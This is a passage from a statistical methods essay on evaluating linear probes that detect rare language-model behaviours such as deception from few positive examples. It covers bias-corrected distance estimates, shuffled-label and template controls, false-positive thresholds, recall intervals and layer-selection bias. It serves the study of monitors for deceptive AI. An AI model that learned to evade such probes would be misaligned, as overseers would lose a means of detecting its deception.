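where D is the true value. With 1,750 negatives, a true value of 4,096 would look like about 1,230, but a true value of 48 would look like 47. Their corrected estimator averages only over products of different examples, and needs at least four. They tested it on Llama 3 activations for 483 sentences in each of nine languages. It stayed almost constant as they reduced the number of sentences, while the usual estimate fell.

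To estimate the spike ratio, Aoshima and Yata split the sample in half and subtract each half's mean from its examples. They then take the dot product of every example in one half with every example in the other, and divide by √((n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the halves. The sum of the squares of these scaled products estimates tr(Σ²), and the largest singular value of the matrix they form estimates λ₁. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, no example's own length enters the estimate.

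The rule for calling a direction spiked depends on the sample size. With 1,750 negatives, the leading direction counts as spiked if the ratio is above about 0.06. The direction with variance 100 in the earlier example had a ratio of 0.71, so it would clearly count. If the spike comes from massive activations, the researcher can leave out the tokens responsible and repeat the check.

The positives may have a different covariance from the negatives. Five positives are enough to estimate tr(Σ₊), but in the worked example the estimate of tr(Σ₊²) has a standard error of nearly half its value. The trace of S₊S₋ is a more reliable comparison because it combines the few positives with the many negatives. If it is close to the negatives' tr(Σ²), the two classes probably vary to a similar extent in the directions that matter.

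### Estimating Δ without bias

The squared distance between the two training means overestimates Δ, because the noise left in the means adds tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋ on average. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, the expected result is

64 + 819 + 2 = 885

or almost 14 times the true Δ. Using 885 in the AUROC formula would predict a perfect ranking, when the true figure is 0.94.

Aoshima and Yata (2016), in *Two-sample tests for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models*, subtract an estimate of the extra noise:

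Δ̂ = ‖m₊ − m₋‖² − tr(S₊)/n₊ − tr(S₋)/n₋

This gives the right answer on average, whatever the covariances are, as long as the examples are independent. They also give its exact variance, which for equal covariances is

2 tr(Σ²)[1/(n₊(n₊ − 1)) + 1/(n₋(n₋ − 1))] + 4 tr(Σ²)/(n₊n₋) + 4 μᵀΣμ(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

In the worked example this variance is about 463, so the standard deviation is 21.5. Estimates one standard deviation below and above the true value would predict AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.98. Five positives are therefore enough to show that there is probably a signal, but too few for a precise forecast. With ten positives the standard deviation falls to about 11, and with two it is 65, as large as Δ. A signal-free direction of variance 100 would raise the standard deviation with five positives from 21.5 to about 38, which is a good reason to check for spikes first.

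A shared template also biases the estimate. If all five positives use one template that accounts for 10% of their noise variance, Δ̂ averages 474 instead of 64. No calculation on those five examples can separate the template from the behaviour, because all the positives share both. If the positives come from two sources, the researcher can estimate Δ for each source and compare the results with an estimate that uses only pairs from different sources.

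### The predicted learning curve

A researcher can use the AUROC formula to predict how a mean-difference probe will perform with fewer positives. The formula needs Δ̂, the negatives' covariance and the overlap μᵀΣμ. The same two-sample paper gives an unbiased estimate of the overlap, which weights the dot products with the covariance. In the worked example, the overlap is only 7% of the variance in the scores, so a rough estimate is good enough.

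To test the prediction, the researcher trains probes on every subset of one, two or four positives and ranks the positives left out against held-out negatives. This test is weak with only five positives, because even with unlimited negatives, the average AUROC from leaving out one positive at a time has a standard error of at least 0.06, almost as large as the predicted rise from 0.84 to 0.91. Repeating the subsampling adds no new positives, but it averages out the effect of any particular split. *Estimating misclassification error* reports that researchers commonly repeat cross-validation 10 to 30 times for this reason.

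*Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) reports a similar limit in classifying cells by their light spectra. Repeated cross-validation on a small data set recovered the general shape of the learning curve for red blood cells, which were very easy to recognise. It could not reliably do so for harder cell types, because that required more than 75 test cases.

A researcher could test the formula more rigorously on a related behaviour with hundreds of labels, such as instructed lying, using the same model and layer. They could measure the geometry from all the labels, predict the AUROC of a probe trained on five positives, and compare that prediction with the average AUROC of probes trained on hundreds of random sets of five. A large error would count against the formula for that layer. A good match would support it, but would not show how strong the signal is for the rare behaviour.

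### Shuffled labels

A researcher can shuffle the training labels to see what the same procedure produces when labels and activations are unrelated. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this within each training fold and leaves the test labels unchanged. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, a shuffled probe is usually trained on five random negatives labelled as positive. Its AUROC should average 0.5, but if the test set has only five real positives, about one shuffled probe in 40 will score above 0.75 by chance. The researcher should therefore look at the whole distribution of shuffled scores.

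This kind of shuffle doesn't detect near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a better control for that in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what the activations represent. For a safety probe, the equivalent is to give each template one random label in both sets. An AUROC well above 0.5 on those labels means the probe can recognise templates.

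*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control can be a trivial task that looks nothing like natural language, and that the best model for it memorises. The objection matters less when the aim is to find duplicates. But a low score on the control still doesn't show that the probe detects deception rather than, for example, the topic of the text.

A deception researcher could test whether topic explains a probe's performance by shuffling labels within each topic, provided that each topic includes both classes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for position in a model's reasoning, because position alone could predict success. It shuffled labels among examples at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. All 50 real probes did better than these controls,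 by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Probes from separate halves

The researcher can measure how much of the weight vector is noise by splitting each class in two, training a separate probe on each half, and computing the cosine between the two weight vectors. With two positives in one half and three in the other, the expected cosine in the worked example is 0.04. A value near 0.5 would mean that the signal is much stronger than assumed or that the two halves share a template.

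The measured cosine between the two halves' mean-difference vectors will almost automatically agree with the cosine predicted from Δ̂. The noise in the halves is unrelated, so the dot product of the two vectors averages exactly Δ, which means the check is not independent of the estimate of Δ. The check is more useful if each half comes from a different source, since a template used in only one half then adds nothing to the expected dot product. It also works for ridge probes, whose noise is harder to calculate.

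The researcher should keep the sign of each cosine when averaging. Gao and colleagues averaged absolute values when they measured stability. This makes little difference for cosines near 0.9, but for cosines near zero it would turn pure noise into a small positive average.

### The threshold and the tail of the scores

If the threshold is set so that exactly 1% of the held-out negatives score above it, the false-positive rate on new data can still exceed 1%. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, by Tong, Feng and Li (2016), this approach exceeded the target about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li instead set the threshold at one of the highest held-out scores, chosen so that the chance of exceeding the target is small. For a 1% target and at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, their method needs at least 299 negatives.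 With 1,000 negatives, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. In the worked example, the stricter threshold lowers recall from 43% to about a third.

A researcher can use the same scores to test whether the noise has Gaussian tails. For a Gaussian, the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and a researcher with 1,000 negatives can estimate that point to within about 0.12 standard deviations. If the top 1% began at 3 standard deviations instead, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be only about 20%, assuming the positives were still Gaussian. This check needs no extra positives and could show why a probe with a good AUROC has poor recall.

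### How little ten test positives prove

Suppose the researcher later finds ten new positives and the probe detects all of them. The exact 95% interval for its recall is 69% to 100%, because a probe with a recall of 69% would still detect all ten about 2.5% of the time. If the probe detects five out of five, the lower limit is 48%. The probe would have to detect 36 out of 36 for the lower limit to exceed 90%.

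The normal approximation gives a zero-width interval for ten successes out of ten. The bootstrap does too, because resampling ten successes always produces ten successes. *Position* (2025) argues against using the normal approximation for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred examples. It also found that bootstrap intervals performed poorly, while Bayesian intervals and more suitable frequentist ones were much more reliable.

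Ten positives can rule out a prediction that is badly wrong. If the true recall were 43%, as in the worked example, the probe would detect all ten only about once in 5,000 tries. Detecting four of the ten would fit the prediction, but also any recall from 12% to 74%. According to *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, narrowing the interval to ten percentage points takes about 140 test cases when the expected recall is 90%.

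### Choosing the layer and penalty

A researcher who tries every layer of an 80-layer model has many chances to find a good score by luck. Suppose no layer contains signal and the researcher scores each one on the same five positives. If the layers behaved independently, the best of ten layers would typically have an AUROC of about 0.70, and the best of 80 about 0.80. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but trying several penalties at each layer would increase it.

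*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured this effect on simulated gene data with 40 examples, 6,000 features and no difference between the classes. Varma and Simon chose each classifier's settings by cross-validation and reported the error from the same cross-validation. The true error was 50%, but the reported error was below 30% in 18.5% of data sets for one method and in 38% for an SVM. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) found that published studies using machine learning to identify autism tended to report higher accuracy when their samples were smaller, which suggests a similar problem.

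Nested cross-validation removes most of the bias. An inner loop chooses the settings, and an outer loop tests the result on examples that the inner loop never used. But with five positives, each inner loop has only four, so its choice is little better than a guess. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the penalty for their main results and took the layer for their spam probes from earlier work. They also tried tuning the penalty, but they did so on a separate balanced pool that they left out of their counts of positive examples, and a developer with only five positives would not have such a pool.

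It is safer to choose the layer and penalty on a related behaviour with plenty of labels and keep both fixed. If the researcher has already searched over layers using the five positives, they can repeat the entire search with shuffled labels to see how high a score luck alone can produce.
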